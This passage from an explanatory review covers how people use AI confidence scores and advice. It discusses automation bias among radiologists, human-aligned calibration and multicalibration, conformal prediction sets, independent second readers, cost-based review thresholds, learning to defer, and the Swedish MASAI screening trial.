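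Whether this loss of trust is a mistake depends on what caused the failures. In the game, the fault disappeared after five questions, so continued caution cost money. In an office, five confident failures in a row could mean that the incoming data have changed, and a reviewer who immediately trusted the score again would be taking a bigger risk. The results suggest that an office that has fixed a fault like this should tell its reviewers, since they will take a long time to notice the fix themselves.

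The game also helps explain why exaggerated confidence worked in the study by Vodrahalli and colleagues. Their participants never learned which advice was wrong. With feedback, they would eventually have discovered that some high-confidence advice was wrong, and the early gain might not have lasted.

### Advice that replaces "I don't know"

A reviewer has to recognize that they don't know the answer before they can send a case to someone else. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether advice makes people less likely to recognize this. Across five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. Some could consult a language model, Step 3.5 Flash, which the researchers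 used because it almost always got these questions wrong.

In the first experiment, people without the model declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 6%. In a repeat, the figures were 44% and 3%. Across all groups with no money at stake, people without the model were right on 27.5% of the questions and people with it on 9.2%. People with the model answered more questions but got fewer right, so using it must have led them to answer some questions wrongly that they would have gotten right alone. In the one experiment that measured confidence, average confidence in their answers was 30 out of 100 for people without the model and 76 for people with it.

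Three of the experiments also paid some participants 10 cents for a right answer and charged them 10 cents for a wrong one. When the researchers repeated this rule beside every question, people consulted the model on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3. Their accuracy rose from 11% to 16%, and they declined to answer 8% of the questions instead of 2%. People without the model declined to answer 41% under the same rule. The results were similar in the last experiment, where the model's answer appeared automatically.

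Marcoccia and colleagues argue that relying on the model can't have been sensible delegation, because its advice was nearly always wrong. But the participants didn't know that. Someone who has found chatbots reliable on other subjects might reasonably expect their answers to be better than a guess, and newer models did answer several of these questions correctly. Following the advice on these questions was bound to turn out badly, but that doesn't show it was unreasonable at the time. The experiments are stronger evidence that people didn't notice the model was giving advice beyond its knowledge, even when their own ignorance might have made them suspicious.

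The advice also came without a confidence score. According to an IBM Think interview with Capraro, the experiments did not test whether uncertainty labels would reduce the misplaced confidence. A low score might well have brought back some of the "I don't know" answers. But a confident failure would have a high score, which could only make the advice more persuasive.

### Radiologists who see wrong suggestions

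Most of these participants were members of the public doing unfamiliar tasks for small payments. Wrong suggestions also influence radiologists, who know their task well. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues studied how suggestions affected 27 radiologists of varying experience rating mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), the radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were right, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

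| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings, right suggestion | Correct ratings, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group gave the correct rating less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The table compares right suggestions with wrong ones, so the drop includes any benefit from the right ones and doesn't measure how much worse radiologists did than they would have done alone. A product wrong on 30% of cases would also be unusually bad, and reviewers might behave differently when errors are rare.

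A later eye-tracking study, described in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, suggests how the harm comes about. When the AI failed to mark a cancer, radiologists' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% to 39%, and they looked at those images less often and for less time. A missing mark may therefore discourage the inspection that would reveal the error.

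Very experienced readers have resisted wrong advice in at least one experiment. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked for weak, bulging blood vessels in brain scans, and on some scans the AI marked harmless features as suspicious. With the AI, the share of these scans that readers called unremarkable fell from 63% to 23% among inexperienced readers and from 60% to 47% among moderately experienced readers, but stayed at 63% among the very experienced. These percentages come from only 30 ratings per group, so the difference from the mammography results could be partly chance. The AI's errors were also of a different kind, because an expert can examine a false mark and dismiss it but has no such prompt to look for a cancer that the AI hasn't marked.

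Incorrect AI advice can mislead experts in other specialties. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (2026) reviews experiments on chest X-rays in which clinicians, including experts, followed incorrect advice even after hearing that the system was unreliable. In pathology, an AI assistant improved readers' overall performance but led them to accept wrong suggestions on hard cases.

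### What carries over from the public to experts

The experiments with the public varied the model's confidence score, so they can show the effect of changing it. The mammography and aneurysm experiments, which tested experts, varied whether the advice was right. They show how far experts defer to the advice, but not whether an accurate confidence score would help them judge when to defer. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) mentions showing the probability of each output as a possible way to reduce overreliance among radiologists. The evidence for that proposal comes mainly from experiments in which members of the public guessed incomes and identified cities.

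Radiologists would probably respond to a confidence score at least somewhat, since people changed their answers in response to both numbers and verbal labels on several kinds of task. The finding that the score doesn't improve accuracy is less certain to apply to radiologists. Zhang and colleagues' participants were less accurate than the model even when its confidence was low, but an experienced radiologist may be more accurate than the model on those cases. A low score could then be much more useful to the radiologist than it was to those participants.

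The gains from exaggerated confidence are the least likely to carry over to experts, because those gains depended on advice far more accurate than the people receiving it. An expert who is nearly as accurate as the model, or more accurate, has more correct answers to lose by deferring to it. The radiologists' results show that such losses can be large even without a high confidence score on the screen.

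A direct test would have the same experts read comparable cases with no score, with a calibrated score and with an inflated score, while the labels stayed the same. It would also need to report the model's confident failures separately, because overall accuracy could improve entirely through low-score cases while the experts accepted more of the high-score errors.

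## What the reviewer knows that the model does not

A calibrated confidence reflects only what the model can work out from its inputs, but a reviewer may know something else about the case. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a doctor who assesses photographs of skin conditions sent in by patients. If the doctor has no information beyond the model's, a calibrated probability is all the doctor needs. The best policy is to choose a cut-off based on how harmful each kind of error is and act whenever the probability is above it. Software could do that as well as a doctor, though a clinic may still want a doctor involved for liability reasons.

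Even when the model is perfectly calibrated, a doctor who can also question the patients can make better estimates. Suppose the model gives 100 patients a 30% chance of melanoma, and 30 of them have it. The doctor asks each patient whether their mole has changed recently. Forty say yes, and 24 of those 40 have melanoma. The chance is then 60% for them and 10% for the other 60 patients, so 30% is no longer the right estimate for any of them.

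A sensible doctor would combine the model's probability of melanoma with their own suspicion. Leaning further toward melanoma as either one rises can be the wrong way to do this, even though it is the obvious one.

### A theorem about trusting higher numbers more

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, study decisions with two options, such as whether to treat a patient. The model gives a probability $b$ that some event will occur, and the reviewer forms their own confidence $h$ in the same event before seeing $b$. A decision rule is monotone if raising $b$, $h$ or both never changes its recommendation from acting to not acting. They argue that a rational reviewer's decisions will be monotone. For example, a doctor who would treat a patient when both numbers are 70% should also do so when both are 80%.

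They prove that in infinitely many situations, every monotone rule is worse than the best rule, even though the model is perfectly calibrated and the event becomes more common as the reviewer's confidence rises. Here is an invented example with two levels of each number.

| Model's probability | Reviewer's confidence | Share of cases | Event rate | Best prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Low | 25% | 0.55 | Event |
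| 0.4 | High | 25% | 0.25 | No event |
| 0.7 | Low | 12.5% | 0.40 | No event |
| 0.7 | High | 37.5% | 0.80 | Event |

The model is calibrated. The cases where it predicts 0.4 fall into two equally large groups whose event rates average 0.40. Where it predicts 0.7, three-quarters of the cases have an event rate of 0.80 and one-quarter have a rate of 0.40, which averages 0.70. The reviewer's confidence is also informative, since the event occurs in 50% of cases when the reviewer's confidence is low and 58% when it is high.

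The best rule predicts the event in the first and last groups, and it is right in

$$0.25 \times 0.55 + 0.25 \times 0.75 + 0.125 \times 0.60 + 0.375 \times 0.80 = 70\%$$

of cases. But this rule isn't monotone. It predicts the event when both numbers are low, and predicts no event when just one of them rises. A monotone rule that predicts the event when both numbers are low has to predict it everywhere, and would be right only 55% of the time. The best monotone rule predicts the event only when both numbers are high, and is right 67.5% of the time. That still beats the model alone, which would be right 65% of the time with a cut-off of 0.5.

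A pattern like this could arise if, among the scans to which the model gives 0.4, the reviewer is usually alarmed by a harmless scar. Calibration averages over all levels of the reviewer's confidence, so it doesn't constrain the event rate at each level. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez show that the problem can remain even if the model gives the exact probability of the event given its inputs, because the reviewer's confidence also depends on other information. A better model of the same inputs might therefore not help.

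The theorem proves that such situations exist, but not that they are common. A reviewer with good records could also find them, but would have to accept that a higher confidence score is sometimes a reason for doubt.

### Human alignment and multicalibration

Human alignment is the condition under which trusting higher numbers more is safe. A model is perfectly aligned with a reviewer if the event is never less common when both numbers are at least as high:

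$$P(Y=1 \mid b, h) \le P(Y=1 \mid b', h') \quad \text{whenever } b \le b' \text{ and } h \le h'.$$

With perfect alignment, some monotone rule is as good as the best rule. Otherwise, the possible loss is proportional to the size of the violations. If a right decision earns one point and a wrong one earns nothing, the best monotone rule loses at most 2.5 times the largest violation. In the invented example, the largest violation is 0.30, the fall in the event rate from 0.55 to 0.25 in the first two rows. The bound therefore allows a loss of 75 percentage points, but the actual loss is 2.5, so the bound is a poor guide to the loss misalignment causes in practice.

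Multicalibration, which means calibration within several groups at once, can achieve alignment if the groups are the levels of the reviewer's own confidence. If the model is calibrated within each level, the event occurs in 60% of cases with a displayed probability of 0.6, whether the reviewer's confidence was low or high. A higher displayed probability then always means a higher event rate, as alignment requires.

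To multicalibrate a model in this way, an engineer collects labelled cases on which the reviewer has already recorded their confidence. The engineer then applies histogram binning separately at each level of that confidence, so the display shows the event rate observed in each bin. In the example, a displayed 0.4 would change to 0.55 when the reviewer's confidence was low and to 0.25 when it was high. A displayed 0.7 would change to 0.4 or 0.8. A reviewer who predicted the event whenever the display was above 0.5 would then be right 70% of the time.

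This method needs enough labelled cases at every level. The reviewer also has to record their confidence before seeing the model's output, as participants did on a seven-point scale in *More Isn't Always Better* (2026).

The multicalibrated number already reflects the reviewer's recorded confidence, so a reviewer who adjusts it for the same suspicion counts that suspicion twice. Software could apply the cut-off just as well, unless the reviewer knows something the recorded confidence doesn't capture.

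The 2023 paper looks for the effects of misalignment in 15,063 predictions that Vodrahalli and colleagues had collected from 471 people about paintings, cities, incomes and sarcasm. Whatever their own confidence, people moved further toward predicting the event when the displayed probability was higher, as the theory assumes. Alignment was best for cities, the only task on which people with the advice outperformed the advice alone.

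The other tasks fit the theory less well. The income task had by far the worst alignment, yet people with the advice almost matched it. Their AUROC for the event itself was 0.799, compared with 0.800 for the advice alone. Alignment was much better for the paintings task, but people fell well short of the advice, at 0.820 compared with 0.867. Four tasks that differ in many other ways can't settle the question, and Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez called for an experiment that varied alignment within one task.

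### A card game with adjustable alignment

*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) describes an experiment that recruited 703 people for an online card game, 302 of them only to supply data for multicalibration. In each of 24 rounds, participants saw 21 of the 65 red and black cards in a pile. They stated their confidence that a card drawn at random from the pile would be red, guessed its color, saw an AI's probability of red, and could then change both answers. They gained a point for each right guess and lost a point for each wrong one.

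The AI was perfectly calibrated by design. Each of its probabilities appeared in two rounds, once with a pile redder than the probability implied and once with a pile less red by the same amount. Three groups of about 100 people had the same AI, but the researchers chose the 21 cards differently for each group. One group saw a fair sample, a second saw cards biased away from the AI's probability, and a third saw cards biased toward it.

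The third group had the worst alignment. Its largest violation was 0.20, compared with 0.06 for the fair sample and 0.10 for the cards biased away from the AI. If the AI gave 60% and the pile was 70% red, participants in the third group tended to see too few red cards and be less confident in red. If the pile was only 50% red, they tended to see too many. So for the same AI probability, lower confidence in red went with a higher chance of red, as in the first two rows of the invented example.

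Alignment mattered most when a participant's first guess was not the pile's majority color. In those rounds, participants in the two better-aligned groups switched to the majority color at rates at least 15 percentage points higher than those in the third group.

The theorem explains little of that difference, because the best monotone rule was almost equally accurate in all the groups. A more likely explanation is that the bias toward the AI's probability made participants and the AI wrong on the same cases, so someone whose first guess was wrong would often see that the AI agreed. Disagreements between the first guess and the AI were less common in the third group. If so, participants benefited when the AI made different mistakes from their own.

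A fourth group saw cards chosen the same way as the third group's, but their AI was multicalibrated. The largest violation fell from 0.20 to 0.12, and participants chose the majority color about 2 percentage points more often. The evidence for this gain was strong when the first guess was right and weak when it was wrong. More data might allow a finer correction, but in these results multicalibration is a small improvement.

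### Learning when to trust the number

Alignment might also help a reviewer learn faster from experience. Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, measure learning by regret, the total amount a learner loses compared with someone who knew the best rule from the start. Let $|\mathcal{H}|$ be the number of levels of the reviewer's confidence, $|\mathcal{B}|$ the number of different probabilities the model can output, and $T$ the number of decisions. They prove that without alignment, any way of learning will in some situations have a regret of at least the order of

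$$\sqrt{|\mathcal{H}| \cdot |\mathcal{B}| \cdot T}.$$

With perfect alignment, a simple algorithm keeps regret to the order of $\sqrt{|\mathcal{H}| \cdot T \log T}$, which doesn't depend on how many probabilities the model can output. If a reviewer has four levels of confidence and the model outputs whole percentages from 1 to 100, the reviewer might have to learn the right decision separately for each of the 400 combinations without alignment. Alignment reduces this to learning four cut-offs on the model's probability, because the best rule then has a single cut-off for each level of the reviewer's confidence.

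They then replayed the records of the card game and the four earlier tasks. Algorithms that looked for cut-offs had lower regret than one that learned each combination separately, in every group and task except incomes. Perfect alignment wasn't necessary as long as the event rate rose fairly steadily with the model's probability at each level of human confidence, which it didn't for incomes.

The learners in these tests were algorithms, so the results don't show how quickly a person would learn. The analysis also assumes that the learner finds out the right answer after every decision. A bank that refuses a loan never learns whether the customer would have repaid it, and an office rarely checks the labels it accepts automatically.

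### Using a model to train people's own judgment

A display that helps people make decisions may not be the one that best teaches them to judge their own certainty. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (November 2026) tests whether an AI's output can teach this. Three hundred novices estimated the probability that pictures of white blood cells showed blasts, immature cells that can be a sign of cancer. They judged 100 cells and learned the right answer after each one. They then judged 100 more, seeing an AI's output after each judgment instead of the answer. In the final test they saw neither.

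Three groups of 100 people learned from the same 94% accurate neural network, but each group saw its output in a different form. One group saw its original probabilities, which were too cautious for such an accurate model because engineers had trained it to imitate human estimates. Another saw recalibrated probabilities, which were below 10% or above 90% for more than four-fifths of the cells. The last group saw only the words "blast" or "non-blast".

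Only the original, miscalibrated probabilities improved people's calibration in the final test. That group's squared calibration error fell from 0.063 to 0.041, so the typical gap between their estimates and the actual frequencies shrank from about 25 percentage points to 20. The error hardly changed in the other two groups.

The novices started out much too certain. They were right about 70% of the time, but almost half of their estimates were either 10% or lower or 90% or higher. The cautious display showed them moderate estimates, and the recalibrated one showed them more examples of extreme ones. The novices became more cautious overall but don't seem to have learned which cells were difficult, because accuracy rose by only 3 or 4 points, and by about the same amount in all three groups.

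The experiment measured people's judgment after the AI was removed, so it isn't evidence that an office should show its reviewers miscalibrated numbers while they work. With the AI present, a novice who is right 70% of the time should usually defer to a model that is right 94% of the time, and the recalibrated display makes that clearer. The exaggerated advice in the study by Vodrahalli and colleagues improved decisions for a similar reason, but the new results suggest that such advice would be a bad example to learn from.

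An office could use a cautious display in training and a calibrated one at work, as long as it told people which one they were using. The best training display also depends on the learner, and someone who is already too cautious would presumably need the opposite. The experiment was a single session, so nobody knows how long the improvement would last or whether experts would benefit.

The paper also cites evidence that people's confidence drifts toward that of an AI they work with. That would be a problem for multicalibration, because a correction fitted to a reviewer's confidence in January might not fit in June.

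### Prediction sets

A display can list every plausible label instead of showing one label and its confidence score. Conformal prediction builds such lists so that they contain the right label at a chosen rate, such as 90%.

Suppose an engineer has 99 held-out cases. For each case, the engineer computes a score of 1 minus the probability the classifier gave to the correct class, so a high score means the classifier did badly. The engineer then sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the 90th, because $(99+1) \times 0.90 = 90$. If the 90th score is 0.85, the set for a new case contains every class whose own score would be at most 0.85, which means every class with a probability of at least 0.15. In general, with $n$ labelled cases and a permitted error rate $\alpha$, the cut-off $\hat q$ is the $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$-th smallest score, and the set is

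$$C(x) = \{\,y : 1 - p_y(x) \le \hat q\,\}.$$

If an animal photograph has probabilities of 0.84 for cat, 0.11 for dog and 0.04 for fox, its set contains only "cat". With probabilities of 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05, the set contains "cat" and "dog", and with 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 it contains all three. A larger set means greater uncertainty.

The guarantee holds as long as the new case is like the 99 old ones, even if the probabilities are not calibrated. The new case's score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of falling in the lowest 90. Distribution shift breaks this assumption, which recalibration also relies on.

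The 90% is also an average over cases. The sets could contain the right label 95% of the time on four-fifths of the cases and only 70% of the time on the rest. Hullman and colleagues note that researchers sometimes wrongly describe the guarantee as holding for each individual case, which no method can achieve without further assumptions about the data.

Prediction sets are little help with confident failures. If a classifier labels a fox "cat" at 98%, no other class can reach the 15% threshold for inclusion in the set, so the reviewer sees only "cat", as they would for an easy photograph of a cat.

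*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomized trial of such sets with 450 people. The tasks were to name an object photographed from an odd angle and shown for about a fifth of a second, to identify the emotion in an online comment, and to say what kind of thing a name in a sentence referred to. On each task, 50 people worked alone, 50 saw the model's three most probable labels, and 50 saw a conformal set. The researchers matched the top-three lists and the conformal sets so that both contained the right label about equally often.

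People given conformal sets were more accurate than people given three labels on all three tasks. On the emotion task, their accuracy was 59.1%, compared with 55.4%. The conformal sets averaged between 1.7 and 2.5 labels, so people had fewer to choose from, and the size of the set indicated which cases were hard. The sets helped most when they contained only one label.

But the model's top label alone was right 67.2% of the time for emotions, so people would have done better by always accepting it. The same was true for names. People with conformal sets beat the model only on the object task, where people working alone beat it too. The trial also had no group that saw the top label with a calibrated confidence score, so it doesn't show that sets are better than a single confidence score.

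A set also leaves out how likely each label is, which matters for a decision. "Benign or aggressive cancer" could mean that the two are equally likely or that one is five times as likely as the other. Hullman and colleagues conclude that the best way to use a set is not well defined. Some people form their own opinion and check whether it is in the set, while others consider only the listed labels. A very cautious doctor might choose the treatment whose worst outcome across the listed conditions is least bad. *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (2026) instead works out how to choose the action that minimizes expected loss, but a reviewer would need software to do this. Sets seem most useful when the reviewer needs the list itself, for example to remind a hurried doctor to rule out a dangerous condition.

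### Judging before seeing the output

The other option is to have a person judge the case before seeing the model's output. Judging first may not be enough, because people are slow to change an answer once they have committed to it. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, therefore propose leaving the first person out of the final comparison. If that person and the AI independently give the same answer, the office accepts it. If they disagree, a second person, who hasn't seen the AI's answer either, decides between them.

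They tested this arrangement by recombining more than 41,000 existing human judgments from ten datasets, on subjects such as skin cancer, colonoscopy, fake videos and online reviews. In all ten datasets, the arrangement's final answers were more accurate than those of people who received the AI's advice, by 4.5 percentage points overall. The table shows how often the final answer was right when the first person and the AI disagreed.

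| | Person sees the AI's advice | Second person decides independently |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, first person wrong | 34% | 71% |
| AI wrong, first person right | 80% | 47% |

People who saw the advice mostly kept their own answer, whether or not they should have. The independent second person was much more likely to agree with the AI when it was right, but also more likely to make the same mistake when it was wrong. The AI was right 77% of the time, so the gain from the added agreement outweighed the loss from the shared mistakes.

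The second row matters a great deal if the reviewers' job is to catch the model's errors. When the model was wrong, the independent arrangement was about 12 points less accurate than people given advice. This arrangement reduces errors overall but lets more of the model's errors through. The comparison also isn't quite equal, because the independent arrangement needed a second person in 22–49% of cases and the people given advice never had one.

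If the errors were independent, the advantage would be easy to calculate. Suppose each person is right 70% of the time and the AI 80% of the time. The independent arrangement gives a right answer if at least two of the three are right, which happens in

$$0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.2 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.8 \times 0.7 = 82.6\%$$

of cases. People who respond to advice at the rates in the table would be right 75.4% of the time, which is worse than the AI alone.

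Software can also combine one person's independent judgment with the model's probabilities, without a second person. Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers (2021), in *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration*, do this with Bayes' rule. They estimate how often the person chooses each label for each true class, and multiply those rates by the model's recalibrated probabilities. If the person chooses label $i$, the combined probability of class $j$ is

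$$\frac{P(\text{person says } i \mid \text{class } j)\; m_j}{\sum_k P(\text{person says } i \mid \text{class } k)\; m_k},$$

where $m_j$ is the model's recalibrated probability of class $j$.

Suppose the model gives an event a probability of 0.70, and the reviewer says it won't occur. From past cases, the reviewer says this 30% of the time when the event does occur and 80% of the time when it doesn't. The combined probability of the event is

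$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.7}{0.3 \times 0.7 + 0.8 \times 0.3} = 0.47,$$

so the reviewer's answer narrowly wins. If the model had been overconfident and given 0.90, the result would have been 0.77, and the model would have overruled the reviewer. Calibration is valuable here because the software takes the model's number literally.

On small photographs in ten classes, the error rate was 4.6% for people working alone, 6.1% for the model alone, and 2.9% when the person's label was combined with the model's probabilities. On distorted photographs in 16 classes, the error rates were 10.0% for people, 11.1% for the model and 6.6% for the combination. Kerrigan and colleagues found that as few as ten labelled cases were enough to fit the combination method. The method assumes that the person's label and the model's probabilities are unrelated once the true class is known. That assumption would probably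 be false if the person had already seen the model's output.

An independent judgment can reveal a confident failure even when the model's output shows no sign of it. Suppose an office had a second reader label all 8,000 of classifier B's accepted cases without seeing B's labels. If the reader was right 90% of the time and made errors unrelated to B's, the two would disagree on at least 576 of B's 640 confident failures and on 736 of the cases B got right. In practice the reader would probably catch fewer failures, since Berger and colleagues' results suggest that people and models often find the same cases hard. The office would also have to pay for 8,000 more judgments.

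## Choosing which outputs a person reviews

Paying for 8,000 more judgments is worthwhile if they prevent enough harm to justify their cost. An office can set its review threshold by making the same comparison for a single output.

### A threshold from costs

Suppose an output has a probability $q$ of being right. An error costs $L$, a review costs $c$, and a reviewed output still has a probability $r$ of being wrong. Accepting the output costs $(1-q)L$ on average, and reviewing it costs $c + rL$. Review is cheaper when

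$$c + rL < (1-q)L, \quad \text{or} \quad q < 1 - r - \frac{c}{L}.$$

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* derives this rule. If $r$ is 0.1, a review costs €5 and an error costs €100, the office should review outputs with confidence below $1 - 0.1 - 0.05 = 0.85$. An output with confidence 0.80 costs €20 on average to accept and €15 to review. At 0.90, accepting costs €10 and reviewing costs €15. If an error cost €5.50, the threshold would be below zero and no output would be worth reviewing.

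The rule gives every reviewed output the same $r$, which suits a reviewer who redoes each case from scratch. If that reviewer gets 90% of cases right, they should leave an output with $q = 0.95$ alone, because redoing it would double the chance of an error. But many reviewers start from the model's label and look for mistakes. If they correct 90% of the errors and never change a correct label, the chance of an error after review is $0.1(1-q)$, which falls as $q$ rises. The threshold is then higher, and it changes again if the reviewer also makes some correct labels wrong.

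| Reviewer | Chance of error after review | Threshold if an error costs €100 | Threshold if an error costs €1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redoes every case, 90% right | 0.1 | 0.850 | 0.895 |
| Catches 90% of errors | $0.1(1-q)$ | 0.944 | 0.994 |
| Catches 90% of errors, changes 5% of right labels | $0.1(1-q) + 0.05q$ | 0.895 | 0.942 |

For expensive errors, the difference between 0.895 and 0.994 could make the workload several times larger. An office therefore needs to know both how often its reviewers miss errors and how often they introduce them. It can't work out either from a single error rate for reviewed cases.

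### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow's 1957 paper began the theory of selective classification, and Chow gave the rule its classic form in 1970. Chow's rule rejects a case when the probability of the most likely class is below $1 - t$, where $t$ reflects the cost of a rejection relative to an error. With a perfect reviewer, $r$ is 0 and the cost-based rule becomes Chow's rule with $t = c/L$. The costs above give a threshold of 0.95.

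Rejecting the cases least likely to be right leaves the fewest expected errors of any rule that rejects the same share of cases. Any other rule accepts some case that is less likely to be right than one it rejects. If it accepted a case with a 70% chance of being right and rejected one with a 90% chance, for example, swapping the two would lower the expected number of errors without changing the workload.

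The argument assumes that the probabilities are accurate. Classifier B gave its 8,000 accepted outputs a confidence of 0.98, but only 92% of them were right. If the reviewer catches 90% of errors, the threshold is 0.944, so the office would accept all these outputs without review, at an average cost of €8 each. Reviewing them would cost €5 each, plus an average of €0.80 for missed errors. Miscalibration costs this office €2.20 per output, or €17,600 for all 8,000.

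If every error cost the same, the office could use labelled cases to set a cut-off for the raw scores and would not need to calibrate them. Calibration matters more when the costs differ. Suppose a reviewer has time to check one more field on an invoice. The model's confidence is 0.97 for the total, where an error would cost €1,000, and 0.80 for the item description, where an error would cost €20. The expected losses are €30 and €4, so the reviewer should check the total, although the model is more confident about it. Ranking by confidence would select the description, and ranking by expected loss could also give the wrong order if the probabilities were badly calibrated.

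The probability also has to be for the item the office accepts. If an invoice has 20 fields, each with an independent 99% chance of being right, the whole invoice has only an 82% chance of being right.

### Two thresholds

A yes-or-no classifier can make two kinds of error, and they rarely cost the same. Suppose software decides whether two database records describe the same person. Wrongly merging two people's records costs €200, leaving one person's records apart costs €20, and a review by someone who is always right costs €2. If $p$ is the probability of a match, merging without review costs $200(1-p)$ on average, which is less than €2 when $p$ is above 0.99. Keeping the records apart costs $20p$ on average, which is less than €2 when $p$ is below 0.10. A person should review the pairs with $p$ between 0.10 and 0.99.

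*A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* shows that an office that can review only a fixed number of cases should choose those whose predicted probability $p$ is nearest to 0.5, if both types of error are equally bad. A perfect reviewer removes an average of $\min(p, 1-p)$ errors per case, which is largest at $p = 0.5$. Other goals change which cases to review. The F1 score, for example, is a common measure that combines the share of real matches a system finds with the share of its reported matches that are real. The cut-off that maximizes F1 is half the maximum F1 score. If the best F1 is 0.8, the cut-off is 0.4, and the most useful cases to review are no longer those around 0.5.

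The paper also simulated 10,000 cases with three different spreads of probability. The expected number of true matches found depended on the lower threshold but hardly on the upper one, which the paper attributes to most true matches having probabilities near 1. A simpler reason is that a true match above the lower threshold counts as found whether the software or a perfect reviewer accepts it, so moving the upper threshold can't change the count. The upper threshold controls false merges, and an office that measured only the number of true matches found would have no reason to review anything above the lower threshold.

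### Learning to defer

The rules so far ask how likely the model is to be right and assume that the reviewer is equally good at every kind of case. Learning to defer drops that assumption. Let $h(x)$ be the probability that the reviewer would be right on case $x$, and $q(x)$ the probability that the model is. The case should go to the reviewer when

$$q(x) < h(x) - \frac{c}{L},$$

which is the first rule with a different $r$ for each case. Take two scans on which the model is 80% likely to be right, with the same €5 review and €100 error as before. If the reviewer is right 95% of the time on scans like the first, reviewing it costs €10 on average and accepting it costs €20. If the reviewer is right only 70% of the time on scans like the second, reviewing it costs €35, so the model's label should stand. A confidence threshold would treat the two scans alike.

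Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag proposed a widely used way to train such a system. The network gets a "defer" output alongside the ordinary classes. Training rewards it for giving probability to the correct class and, on examples that the human labelled correctly, to "defer". Later researchers extended the idea to choosing among several experts. In 2023, Mozannar and others proved that finding the best linear classifier and deferral rule together is computationally intractable in general.

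These methods need examples with both a correct label and the reviewer's own judgment, made without the model's help. The system learns that reviewer's strengths, so it may misdirect cases after a change of staff.

CoDoC, a system that Google DeepMind (2023) announced for medical images, works with an existing diagnostic model and doesn't need the images themselves. It uses the model's score, the clinicians' decision and the true diagnosis from each past case to learn which scores the model has been more reliable at than the clinicians. For new cases, it uses the model's output at those scores and defers to the clinicians at the rest. The scores don't have to be calibrated, because CoDoC learns from past cases how reliable the model has been in each range of scores.

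In *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues tested CoDoC on mammograms from a UK screening program in which two readers examine every image and a further opinion settles disagreements. CoDoC reduced false positives by 25% without missing more cancers, and cut the clinicians' workload by 66%. In tuberculosis screening, it reduced false positives by 5–15% for three of five commercial AI systems, compared with using either the AI or the clinicians alone.

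These results come from replaying old records, and Google DeepMind calls the settings hypothetical. The replay assumes that clinicians would make the same decisions if they saw only the deferred third of the images. They might not, because those images would be harder on average and a larger share might show cancer.

### AI risk scores in Swedish breast screening

The MASAI trial tested a related arrangement during actual screening. It randomly assigned 105,934 women in southwest Sweden either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with an AI system called Transpara. Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10 (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*). One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.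 Two radiologists also read the 0.7% of examinations that the software failed to score.

The readers saw the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the AI also marked suspicious areas, but the readers were to turn on the marks only after reading the images themselves. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results, which include interval cancers. Interval cancers are those that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years.

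| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. The interval cancer rate was 12% lower, but the confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the difference could be due to chance. The trial was designed to show that the rate was at most 20% higher, and it did. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* says that many Swedish regions have begun to adopt the method. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that none of the trial's analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

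The trial is strong evidence that a model's score can be used to direct human effort, but it provides little evidence about calibrated confidence, because the score is a ranking. The manufacturer set the scale so that about a tenth of examinations would fall at each level, so a score of 7 doesn't mean a 70% chance of cancer. Even these proportions didn't hold exactly in the trial, where 7.2% of examinations scored 10 instead of the expected tenth.

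The trial also tested the triage, the visible scores and the marks together, with no group that had only one of them, so nobody can tell how much of the gain came from assigning readings by score. A radiologist read every examination, including those with the lowest scores, so the trial did not test letting software accept its own outputs. The radiologists often overruled the AI. Hernström and colleagues told them to recall any woman in a special "extra-high risk" group unless the finding was obviously false, but the radiologists recalled only 38.9% of that group.

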